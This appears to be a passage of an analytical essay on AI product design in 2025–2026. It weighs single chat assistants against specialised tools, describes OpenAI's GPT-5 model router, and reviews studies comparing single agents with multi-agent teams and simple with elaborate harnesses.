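How much is wasted depends on when a general worker arrives. Say a firm spends $60,000 on a tailored accounting product that saves it $5,000 a month compared with a plain chat assistant. The product pays for itself after 12 months. The firm loses $20,000 if a general worker that does the job equally well arrives after eight months, but comes out $120,000 ahead if it arrives after three years. Building is worthwhile when *S* × *T* > *C*, where *S* is the monthly saving, *T* the number of months before the general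 worker arrives and *C* the cost. A firm could therefore be certain that general workers are coming and still be right to build. Aschenbrenner had a short wait in mind, since he thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible.

Parts of his forecast have come true. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT Work became able in August to carry out tasks on some websites that require a login. ChatGPT shows the login screen, the user enters a password that is hidden from the model, and the work continues while the user does something else. Nobody has to build a connection between ChatGPT and the site. OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, personal agents that work through a user's own accounts, take the same approach to tasks in private life.

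The same release notes also contain evidence for the other side, since they show that even a company selling a general worker found it useful to build special connections and controls. That August, OpenAI added dedicated links to Gmail, Slack and GitHub, so that a task can start when a message arrives or someone changes a piece of code. A human assistant would just watch the inbox. Some actions also pause until the user approves them.

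A more basic difficulty is that human employees use specialised software too. Bookkeepers work in accounting packages to keep a consistent ledger that an auditor can follow, and a drop-in worker would need the same package for the same reason. The accounting team with several hundred entries to approve would still want its table, whether junior staff or an AI had drafted them. So Aschenbrenner's idea threatens products that make up for a model's weaknesses much more than it threatens products that exist because the work itself is complicated.

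His idea is also as consistent with several agents as with one. A firm that can take on one AI worker can take on three and have one coordinate the others, and the owner might talk only to the coordinator. The forecast of a single conversation would then be correct about the interface, but there would be several agents behind it.

### Language as the general interface

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in April 2025 that chat was an excellent interface, though he knew many people regarded it as a stopgap. He argued that people already interact that way, and that a more rigid interface would have let him communicate far less.

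A conversation can accept requests that the designer of a form didn't anticipate. A form with ten menus of five options each accepts 5¹⁰ different requests, or nearly ten million. But the owner of a small firm can't use it to say that payments to her brother's company are a loan until March unless he has sent an invoice, because the form's designer didn't know about the brother. She can say this in a conversation. If a general model is meant to do jobs that nobody planned for, its interface has to accept requests for those jobs.

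This is a very good reason to keep a text box in every product but a much weaker reason to leave everything else out, and Weil didn't use it to argue for that. He said that people who do the same well-defined task many times may be better off with an interface made for it, and that chat should be the baseline for everything else. The accounting team's approvals are a well-defined, repeated task.

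Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, went further on the same podcast in August 2025. He expected natural language to last but found it limiting to assume that people must take turns in a chat. He compared ChatGPT to MS-DOS, the text-only operating system before Windows. That is a striking comparison from the head of the leading chat assistant, and Karpathy makes nearly the same one when he argues for graphical interfaces.

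The argument from language is about what people can ask for, not what they get back. The owner can describe her brother's loan in one sentence, but she probably doesn't want 147 transactions described to her in sentences.

ChatGPT has developed roughly as Turley's remark suggests. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes it as a shared surface where people and agents work together, and where developers can launch "new native experiences" to 1.2 billion weekly users. So the conversation may remain the place where people start, with other companies' interfaces opening inside it.

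### The GPT-5 router

If people can ask for anything in one box, it seems odd to make them choose a model first. In early 2025, a ChatGPT subscriber had to choose between models such as GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini-high. That February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company hated the model picker as much as its users did and wanted to return to "magic unified intelligence". He said GPT-5 would be one system that combined the company's technology, used all its tools and spent a long time reasoning when a task required it. Subscribers would still get a higher level of intelligence from it than free users.

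OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, with a router that chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model. The company trained the router on signals from real use, such as when people switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. At the same time, it removed GPT-4o, o3 and other older models from the menu.

Users reacted badly, partly because of a technical fault. Altman said the next day that the automatic switch had not worked for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Many were also upset because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some described its removal as losing a friend. Altman quickly agreed to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. Within a week the menu offered "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and Turley later admitted that withdrawing GPT-4o so abruptly had been a mistake.

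The router had done some good, though. According to Altman, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% within days of the launch, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. OpenAI had also raised subscribers' usage limits, so the second increase wasn't all due to the router. But most people had clearly been getting weaker answers than they could have, because they never used the old model menu. This is probably the best evidence for a single chat box that chooses the model for the user.

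That December, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for people on the free and cheapest paid plans. They got the fast model by default and had to choose reasoning themselves. Wired reported that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, since many preferred a quick answer to a better, slower one.

By late 2026 people had more to choose from than before GPT-5. They now had to choose a part of the product as well as a level of thinking. GPT-6 launched in September in Work and Codex but not in Chat. In TechRadar's *GPT-6 just exposed something confusing about ChatGPT*, a writer who had never bothered with the slider between Chat and Work suspected that most readers hadn't either. GPT-6 Sol reached Chat within weeks, but Plus subscribers still couldn't use GPT-6 Astra there.

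OpenAI has also started teaching people to choose between models themselves, which is the router's job. An October guide, summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *如何用好GPT-6系列AI模型* (2026), recommends GPT-6 Astra for the hardest reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol for complex coding and research, and GPT-6 Luna for routine work such as pulling fields out of invoices. It advises against using the strongest model by default, or the highest thinking level for everyday questions. The guide is mainly for software developers, who care more about cost than someone planning a holiday does.

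People still get attached to particular models, too. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of the model objected in November to losing it and thought its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse.

### Does a router count for this view or against it?

A company with a fast model and a slow one has a strong reason to route requests between them. Suppose people send 1,000 requests, 100 of which need reasoning, and a reasoned answer costs 20 times as much as a quick one.

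| How the company answers | Total cost | Hard requests that get only a quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers to everything | 1,000 | 100 |
| Reasoned answers to everything | 20,000 | 0 |
| Perfect router | 2,900 | 0 |
| Router that misses 20% of hard requests and sends 10% of easy ones to reasoning | 4,230 | 20 |

Even the imperfect router costs almost 80% less than reasoning about every question. But a person who asks one of the 20 hard questions gets a poor answer from a product that answered well that morning, with no obvious explanation. If they had chosen the model from a menu, they would at least know which one had failed.

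OpenAI's router supports the forecast of one chat assistant as a product design, because the user has one conversation and a router doesn't count as an agent. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that one trained network will do everything, since OpenAI wouldn't have needed a router if one network had been both cheap enough and good enough.

The need for a router may be temporary. A single model that can think for longer can do the same job with better information, because it can start on a problem and continue if the problem proves hard. A router has to estimate the difficulty from the request alone. If the single model takes over this job, training would have replaced another component that engineers had added.

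A better model wouldn't necessarily get rid of the menu for choosing how much it thinks. How much thinking an answer deserves depends partly on how serious a mistake would be and how long the person is willing to wait, and the request often doesn't include either. Two people might ask whether a $35 bank fee is normal, one out of curiosity and the other because she is about to close her account. A better model can guess from what it knows about them, or ask, but some people will still want to set the level themselves, especially if they are paying for it.

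## Whether several coordinated agents outperform one

A product can spend more computation on a hard request by letting one model think for longer or by sharing the request among several agents. In direct comparisons with similar amounts of computation, one agent usually does about as well as a team or better, though teams have done much better on work that splits into separate pieces. The evidence is weaker on whether better models will make teams more or less useful.

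### How a team can help or hurt

If an analyst asks how a proposed merger would affect a company, one subagent can read the news while another reads the company's filings and a third reads reports on its operations. Together they read more in an hour than one agent would.

Each subagent also has its own context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A model can lose track of details as its window fills up. A subagent can read 40 filings and pass on half a page, so the full filings don't take up space in the orchestrator's window. An agent that didn't write the report may also notice mistakes that the writer missed, unless both make the same ones.

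The half-page summary can also introduce errors. The subagent has to choose what to leave out before anyone knows what will matter, so it may omit a decisive footnote about pension debts. If it reports last year's revenue as this year's, the orchestrator will use the wrong number unless it checks the filing, and checking every filing would defeat the purpose of delegating. Every agent also uses tokens to read the instructions and background and to write messages to the others.

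Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, attribute to Tran and Kiela a theoretical argument for using a single agent. An agent that makes perfect use of its input is at least as efficient with information as any team, because it can do whatever the team would do without losing information in messages between agents. Real models don't make perfect use of long inputs, so a team could do better, but how much better has to be measured empirically.

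### Why the budget has to be equal

More tokens often improve results however a system uses them. Suppose one agent solves 40% of a set of problems, and a team of three solves 70% using three times as many tokens. If software can recognise a correct answer, three separate attempts by the single agent would use the same number of tokens as the team and solve 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, without coordination (assuming that the attempts succeed or fail independently).

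A fair test therefore gives a single agent and a group of coordinated agents the same budget. Tran and Kiela gave both the same budget of thinking tokens. Yang and Shi report that in this test a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

Researchers also have to decide which tokens to count. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalized the multi-agent team for giving several agents copies of the same text, so Yang and Shi counted only the tokens the models wrote, including hidden reasoning.

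Someone buying an AI product may not care whether a team of agents beats a single agent on the same budget. If a correct result is worth $200, one agent costs $2 and a team costs $8, the team is worth the extra $6 if it raises the chance of success by more than three percentage points. But a single agent might also do better with $8, so the buyer should consider that option too.

### The largest comparison

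The most thorough controlled study is still *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim and colleagues. Its first version, from December 2025, tested 180 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture on four benchmarks. The latest version has six benchmarks and 260 combinations. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and their results are joined together without any comparison.
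- **Centralized:** an orchestrator assigns the work and reads the results over several rounds.
- **Decentralized:** the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all nine are now more than a year old. Every architecture had the same tools and prompts and averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so +81% on Finance Agent means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

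| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an entry-level analyst's work) | 34.9% | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
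| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |
| WorkBench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |

Over all teams and benchmarks the average change was −0.3%. Someone who chose a team without knowing anything about the task would gain nothing.

Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. On Finance Agent, a single agent searched for one thing after another and never got far into the filings, while a team sent agents to look at regulatory news, filings and operations at the same time. On PlanCraft, making a diorite wall takes three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the grid and crafting the wall. In a team, only one of the three agents did necessary work. Another was assigned to research the recipe, which any agent could look up instantly, and the other to check the inventory, which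 they could all already see.

Communication between agents also uses up the token budget. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, while a centralized team averaged 27.7. With the same 4,800-token budget, the single agent would have about 670 tokens per turn for reasoning and the team about 170. Kim and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for reasoning.

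Losing context was less of a problem for some teams than the theory suggests. Single agents lost track of something they had already established in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, compared with about 8% for centralized teams, apparently because the orchestrator recombined the agents' information. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication, had coordination failures in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for centralized teams.

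### How firm is the 45% crossing?

The best-known finding is that teams help while a single agent is weak and hurt once it passes roughly 45% accuracy. The number comes from a regression that predicts a system's success from about 20 terms. Two of them determine whether extra agents help:

0.040 × *n* − 0.236 × *n* × *P*

Here *n* is the logarithm of the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's score on the same benchmark, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The two terms cancel when *P* = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a single-agent accuracy of about 45%.

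Kim and colleagues offer this as a practical rule for choosing an architecture, but its statistical support is rather weak. The 0.040 can't be distinguished from zero (*p* = 0.49), so the crossing could easily be somewhere else. The −0.236 is significant if the 260 results are independent, but they come from only six benchmarks, and it is no longer significant after correcting for that. The single agent's score by itself remains significant after the correction, but this only means that systems do better on benchmarks where one agent does well.

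The rule also doesn't fit all of the averages. Decentralized teams did slightly better on WorkBench even though it is well above 45%, and centralized teams did much worse on Terminal-Bench even though it is well below. With so few benchmarks, much of the pattern could come from the contrast between Finance Agent, whose tasks are hard and divide well, and PlanCraft, whose tasks are easier and don't divide.

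Adding benchmarks has also weakened the statistical model. The share of variation it explains in held-out results has fallen from about half in the first version to 37% in the latest. A penalty for heavy coordination on tasks with many tools, which was clear with four benchmarks, is no longer significant with six. The model still picks the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases, so it seems better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores.

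Kim and colleagues checked the rule on the two new benchmarks, and it predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 cases. But each case had only 20 tasks, and they compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams had done best. Yang and Shi simulated a check of that size. The rule would be right about 74% of the time if a fairly strong effect existed and 60% of the time if there were no effect, so a score of 15 out of 16 would be unlikely in either case.

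It is 60% rather than 50% because of a statistical trap. A team's gain is its own score minus the single agent's. If the single agent gets lucky on a small test, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down, even if the team is no better or worse than before. Yang and Shi show that when researchers plot gains against the single agent's score, the slope tends towards

λ*β* − (1 − λ)

where *β* is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. With λ = 0.8 and no true relationship, the plot would still have a slope of −0.2, and would seem to show that teams help weak agents most. Kim and colleagues' main regression avoids this because it predicts scores instead of gains, but their check on 16 cases doesn't.

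### When the agents serve a customer

Yang and Shi tested the rule themselves in October 2026. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps an airline, retail or telecom customer while following the company's written policy. Another model, GPT-5.2, played the customer. In the telecom tasks, the customer also uses tools on their own device.

Yang and Shi compared the benchmark's standard single agent with a team of three built from the same model. An orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked things up and made changes, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. Each system attempted 50 tasks three times for each combination of model and domain, which came to about 7,950 conversations. They capped the team's output at four times the number of tokens that was enough for three quarters of the single agent's conversations.

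The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Over the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it scored an average of 28 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44.

| Domain and model | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5-nano | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 42.7% | 45.3% |
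| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 77.3% | 66.0% |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 25.3% |
| Telecom, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3% | 10.7% |

The top two rows matter most because they are the only cases clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team will help, and the team lost in both. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the Flash-Lite team matched the single agent but wrote 5.5 times as much as it typically did. The GPT-5-nano team still lost by 10 points.

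The main reason to have a separate policy advisor is to stop the system from making changes it shouldn't. The single agents made wrongful changes in 55 of 1,950 conversations and the teams in 43, a difference too small to mean much. But the teams ran out of budget in 666 conversations, and they failed to make a required change in 268, compared with 126 for the single agents.

But this team had a serious design flaw. Only the database agent could see the definitions of the tools, so the orchestrator often gave orders that made no sense. About a quarter of its orders to change something went through exactly as issued. In a small trial after the main experiment, Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions, and 13 of 18 orders went through. They did not repeat the main experiment with this change. The result is good evidence that a poorly informed team performs worse than one agent,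 but much weaker evidence about a well-designed team.

The test was also inconclusive about whether gains shrink as models improve. The estimated slope was negative, but its confidence interval ran from steeply negative to clearly positive. When Yang and Shi had GPT-4.1 play the airline customer, the GPT-5-nano team beat the single agent by 10 points, so the result can depend on which model plays the customer.

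### One model playing several parts

In many multi-agent systems, the agents are all the same model, each given a different role. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested whether one agent could fill every role. Li turned each agent into a "skill", a description of what the agent does and instructions for doing it. For example, a team with a decomposer, a solver and a verifier became one call to the model, with a section of the answer for each role.

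With GPT-4o-mini as the model, replacing several agents with one changed accuracy from 94% to 92% on school maths problems and from 84% to 88% on questions that require several facts. Accuracy stayed at 100% on a programming test, but that result means little because Li counted any program with valid syntax as a success. The single agent used 54% fewer tokens on average and took half as long. These were easy tasks for a small, old model, but the results suggest that dividing the work into roles wasn't adding much.

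According to the study, one agent should be able to replace a team when the team's agents can take turns without losing anything, see the same history and run the same model. The replacement should fail for debates between opponents, independent attempts in parallel and agents with private information. These conditions are useful for identifying teams that do something one agent couldn't. By this test, one agent could replace a planner that hands its plan to a writer, but not five agents searching separately.

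A single agent can have trouble choosing among many skills. As the library grew from 5 to 200 skills, the model chose the right one reliably up to a certain size, then its accuracy dropped sharply, especially when some skills were similar. Sorting the skills into categories helped. So a single agent that does everything may need some internal organisation, though not necessarily more agents.

Adding agents to a discussion doesn't reliably help. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had between one and eight agents take turns over three rounds, each reading everything written so far. Small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters never benefited. For models with about 70 billion, accuracy generally rose to a peak and then fell as the group grew. It fell most on logical reasoning, by 27% for Llama-3.1-70B between one agent and eight. The study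 didn't hold total token use constant. It rose with the square of the number of agents, so the larger groups did worse despite using far more tokens.

Longer discussions also mean longer inputs, which might have caused the decline, so the researchers padded every discussion to the same length with neutral text. Qwen2.5-72B's score in abstract algebra still peaked with four agents, at 73%, compared with 61% with two and 65% with eight. These differences are small, however. The researchers asked 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the scores for two, four and eight agents correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51.

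### Where a team can keep going

Teams look better when the work is long and software can check every part. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct, and the proof checker Lean verified the proofs. In the single-agent version, an agent writes code, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. In the team version, software breaks the proof into subgoals and gives each one to a separate agent. If an agent decides its subgoal can't be proved, it can request a change to the program, and the system keeps the proofs that still apply.

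The single agent had up to 16 separate attempts of 32 turns each. The team had up to 128 agents with 8 turns each, which is twice as many turns in total. The table gives the share of tasks solved on two benchmarks.

| Model | Verina, separate attempts | Verina, team | Clever, separate attempts | Clever, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
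| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

Three of the four models did better with separate attempts than as a team, even though the team had a higher limit. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest single-agent scores. This fits the 45% rule on Clever, where it scored 33%, but not on Verina, where it scored 56%.

Gloeckle and colleagues also asked when starting a second run becomes better than extending the first. For GPT-5 on Clever, that point came after 22 model calls for a single agent and about 1,200 for a team. The team could use far more computation productively in one attempt because each proved subgoal stayed proved.

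They used this to verify Heapsort, a sorting algorithm considered hard to prove correct. People first divided the job into three routines by hand, and the work then took 357 subagents. Repeating a single attempt that stalls after a few dozen calls might never finish a job like this. This is probably the best argument for teams in the controlled studies, but it depends on having a checker as strict as Lean, and nobody has one for work such as a merger report.

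### Anthropic and Cognition

The best-known disagreement about agent teams is between two companies that build them. In June 2025 Anthropic described the system behind Claude's research feature, in which a lead agent plans a search and starts subagents that look for information in parallel. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which can be split into one small search per company. Simon Willison, who had been sceptical of such systems, wrote after reading the account that he was "sold".

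These systems use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance on a web-browsing test, according to ZenML's summary, so much of the 90% gain may have come from using more tokens. But a single agent may not be able to make good use of four times the tokens once its context window is full, and the 22 and 1,200 calls in WybeCoder suggest that this can happen.

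That same month Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". He later explained in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) that he saw splitting a task among agents as similar to a game of telephone. In his example, a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one subagent might build a background in the style of Super Mario while another builds a bird that doesn't match it, leaving the final agent to combine the two. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, lists two principles: agents should share their full history instead of single messages, and builders should remember that every action contains unstated decisions, which can conflict.

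The two companies disagreed less than their headlines suggested. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, pointed out that both were concerned with getting the right context to each agent. The companies also had different kinds of work in mind. Research subagents mostly read, so they can work on different pages without interfering with each other, whereas coding agents write, and if two of them make different assumptions about the same program, the result won't work.

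Cognition has since changed its position. In March 2026 it released a feature, described in *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), that lets one Devin split a large job among several others. Each works on its own virtual machine and tests its own changes, and the main Devin resolves conflicts. A month later the company wrote, ["Today, the landscape is different"](Cognition (2026)), and described what was working.

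Extra agents now contribute ideas and criticism, but only one agent at a time changes the code, which ZenML describes as keeping writes "single-threaded". In one arrangement, Devin writes a change and a reviewer that hasn't seen the earlier work checks it. The blog gu-log reports that this review finds about two bugs per change, and that about 58% of them are severe. Cognition, Devin's developer, didn't compare this with the same agent reviewing its own work at the same cost, so the results show that review is useful, but not that it requires a separate reviewer.

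Anthropic has become more cautious. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reported that the company's January 2026 guidance warned that most teams of developers don't need several agents, and that such systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. The guidance listed three situations where several agents help: when irrelevant material would fill up one agent's context, when work can proceed in parallel, and when parts of a job need different specialists. panicdev (2026), in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, quotes Anthropic as saying it has seen teams spend months on elaborate designs, only to find that better prompting of one agent did just as well. In April, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advised developers to start with the simplest pattern that could work.

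By spring 2026, the two companies were giving similar advice. Both sell products that use several agents, so their warnings are more convincing than their success stories.

### If models improve and tasks get harder

Anthropic argued in 2025 that once agents are intelligent enough, working in groups becomes a vital way to achieve more, and compared this to human societies, which have advanced much faster than individual people. By contrast, the 45% rule implies that a better agent gains less from a team.

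Both could be right, because people give better models harder tasks. Suppose better models double the odds of success on any given task each year. A task that one agent completes 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) will reach 33% after one year, 45% after about 20 months, and 50% after two years, so a company that builds a team of agents for that task can expect less than two years of benefit. But if people move on each year to tasks with half the odds of success, a single agent will still complete only 20% of the tasks they give it. Teams would then keep helping with the hardest tasks people attempt, even as each particular team became obsolete.

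Harder tasks give a team more room to improve on a single agent, but only if they also divide well. PlanCraft wouldn't suit a team even if a single agent scored 20%, and in Yang and Shi's experiment, the telecom tasks were hard for two of the models, but the team didn't help either of them. The parts also have to be within an agent's ability. A team of eight small models did no better than one, and a task that is too hard for one agent may consist of parts that are all too hard for it.

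The overhead of coordination could change too. Kim and colleagues used the same general prompts for every model, and labs have since begun to train models to coordinate others. If this training makes messages shorter and instructions clearer, the crossing point could rise well above 45%. It could instead fall if models get better at using very long inputs, since one agent would then need less help remembering.

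The forecasts depend partly on which tasks count as demanding when AGI arrives. If AGI comes as a single model, that model will presumably score above 45% on most of the work people do today, so the rule would favour one agent for nearly all of it. Teams of agents would be most useful for projects that now take a whole department and for work that people can't do.

Speed is another reason to use a team. Ten agents that each read a tenth of the documents may be no more accurate than one agent that reads them all, but they will finish much sooner. A firm with a deadline may pay for that speed if it is also willing to manage the risk that agents in teams behave less safely than one alone.

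## Whether better models make the surrounding software unnecessary

A harness does more than coordinate agents. In April 2026 Kilpatrick expected models to take over the work of harnesses within about a year, but a harness has at least three parts, and a model could absorb one and still need the others. The first is the steps people write by hand, such as an instruction to match the bank lines before drafting entries. The second is access to tools, data and the model's own earlier work. The third is deciding what to delegate, which a programmer can do by dividing the job in advance or the model can do as it works. Better models have made many hand-written steps useless, but access is no less valuable than before, and labs have begun to train models to delegate.

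### Deep Research and the scripted search

In 2024, a developer who wanted a research assistant would typically have written a script in which one model call drafted search queries, another picked pages and a third summarised them. OpenAI instead trained Deep Research, released in February 2025, with end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. "End to end" means that the reward depends on the final result, and training adjusts the whole chain of searches and decisions that led to it.

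Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained the choice in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. They argued that machine learning gives you what you optimise for, so a system trained directly for the outcome will do much better than several models joined together. If a company's filing is missing, for example, a script will still go on to the step that summarises it, while a trained agent can look somewhere else. TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025) also lists easier recovery from failures as one benefit of this training.

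The argument is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish a test of the same model with and without a script. *Agents Go Deep*, a news item from the launch, noted that the company had released little about how it built the system.

The separate research mode soon became less distinctive. In July 2025 OpenAI combined Deep Research and Operator, its agent for navigating websites, into ChatGPT agent. In *2025*, a year-end review of language models, Willison (2025) wrote that the Deep Research pattern had "fallen out of fashion" because GPT-5 Thinking and Google's AI mode could produce comparable results in a fraction of the time.

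Models' access to software tools grew over the same period. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, the merged agent had a virtual computer with a text browser, a visual browser, a terminal and connections to other software, all sharing the same state. The general models Willison described also still needed a search engine.

### The same model in different harnesses

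Researchers measure what a harness adds by holding the model fixed and changing the software around it. These changes used to make a large difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a basic setup and 62.2% with a carefully tuned one.

More recent tests of coding agents have found much less. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In February, METR (2026) compared two commercial coding agents with the general harnesses it normally uses, resampling its results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a bare loop of acting and reading the result, in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe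 in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

This doesn't quite show that simple harnesses are better, because Triframe is more complicated than Codex. Before each action, an advisor suggests a strategy, several subagents propose actions and others rate the proposals. The commercial harnesses may also have been at a disadvantage, since companies design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present. Lambert found Claude Code "way better" than code editors running the same model, but was judging it in the setting it was made for.

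Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, separated the parts of a harness more carefully. They used MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions in which an agent can win the equivalent of a medal, and kept the model, hardware and time limit the same. In the plainest version, the model read a description of the problem and returned a whole program as text. Letting the model open files and run commands, in the next version, produced the largest improvement in the study.

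Adding hand-written steps after that helped very little. Brilliantov and colleagues tried four strategies for choosing which earlier solution to build on, and the best beat the worst by 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. One agent that worked for 24 hours with no search plan won medals more often than any of the four. Running the open model GLM 5.2, it won a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of four published harnesses that other researchers had designed for this kind of work.

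The exception was Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, which did slightly better on average in one of the elaborate harnesses. That fits the idea that hand-written steps stop helping as models get stronger, though the confidence intervals overlap. Brilliantov and colleagues also cite a study by Sghaier and colleagues, which found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench across 35 releases of software-engineering harnesses when the model stayed the same.

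However, a simple harness can be expensive to run. The single agent sent its entire history to the model at every turn, so each run cost about $12 in model fees, compared with $2 for AiScientist, one of the published harnesses. This difference hardly mattered here, because a day's use of the hardware cost at least $24. A company whose product has no such hardware bill might keep the more complicated harness to save money.

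Starace's own experiment suggests the opposite. Starace tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The three harnesses were a bare loop, a team with a planner, an actor and a rater, and a version in which the model writes a plan before it starts. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. But on the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between its best and worst harness, compared with 22 points for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points.

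The extra steps probably contributed less than 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and the gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to limit costs, so a written plan may have replaced thinking that the models would normally do. The bare loop had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so some of the gap may come from differences in web access.

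Brilliantov and colleagues therefore have the better evidence on hand-written steps, at least for work where the agent can run its own code and see a score. The gap they found shrinks with stronger models. But when a harness changes what the model can see or remember, the gap can be very large, even for the strongest models.

### How the ARC Prize treats harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs tests meant to measure progress towards AGI. In one of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ordinary people can solve all of the games.

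At first the official leaderboard allowed no custom harnesses, and every model received the same prompt. According to The Decoder, the foundation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence and exclude the human intelligence that goes into a system built for one task. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handcrafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's steps contained its designers' knowledge of the first game, which didn't help with the second.

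In July 2026 OpenAI objected to a different feature of the official setup. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many tokens written. The Decoder reported that Chollet considered such general settings acceptable as long as companies clearly state the settings and the cost.

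The foundation now reports two kinds of result. Its Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness lets each company use its own features for managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores on games that the foundation doesn't publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
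|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

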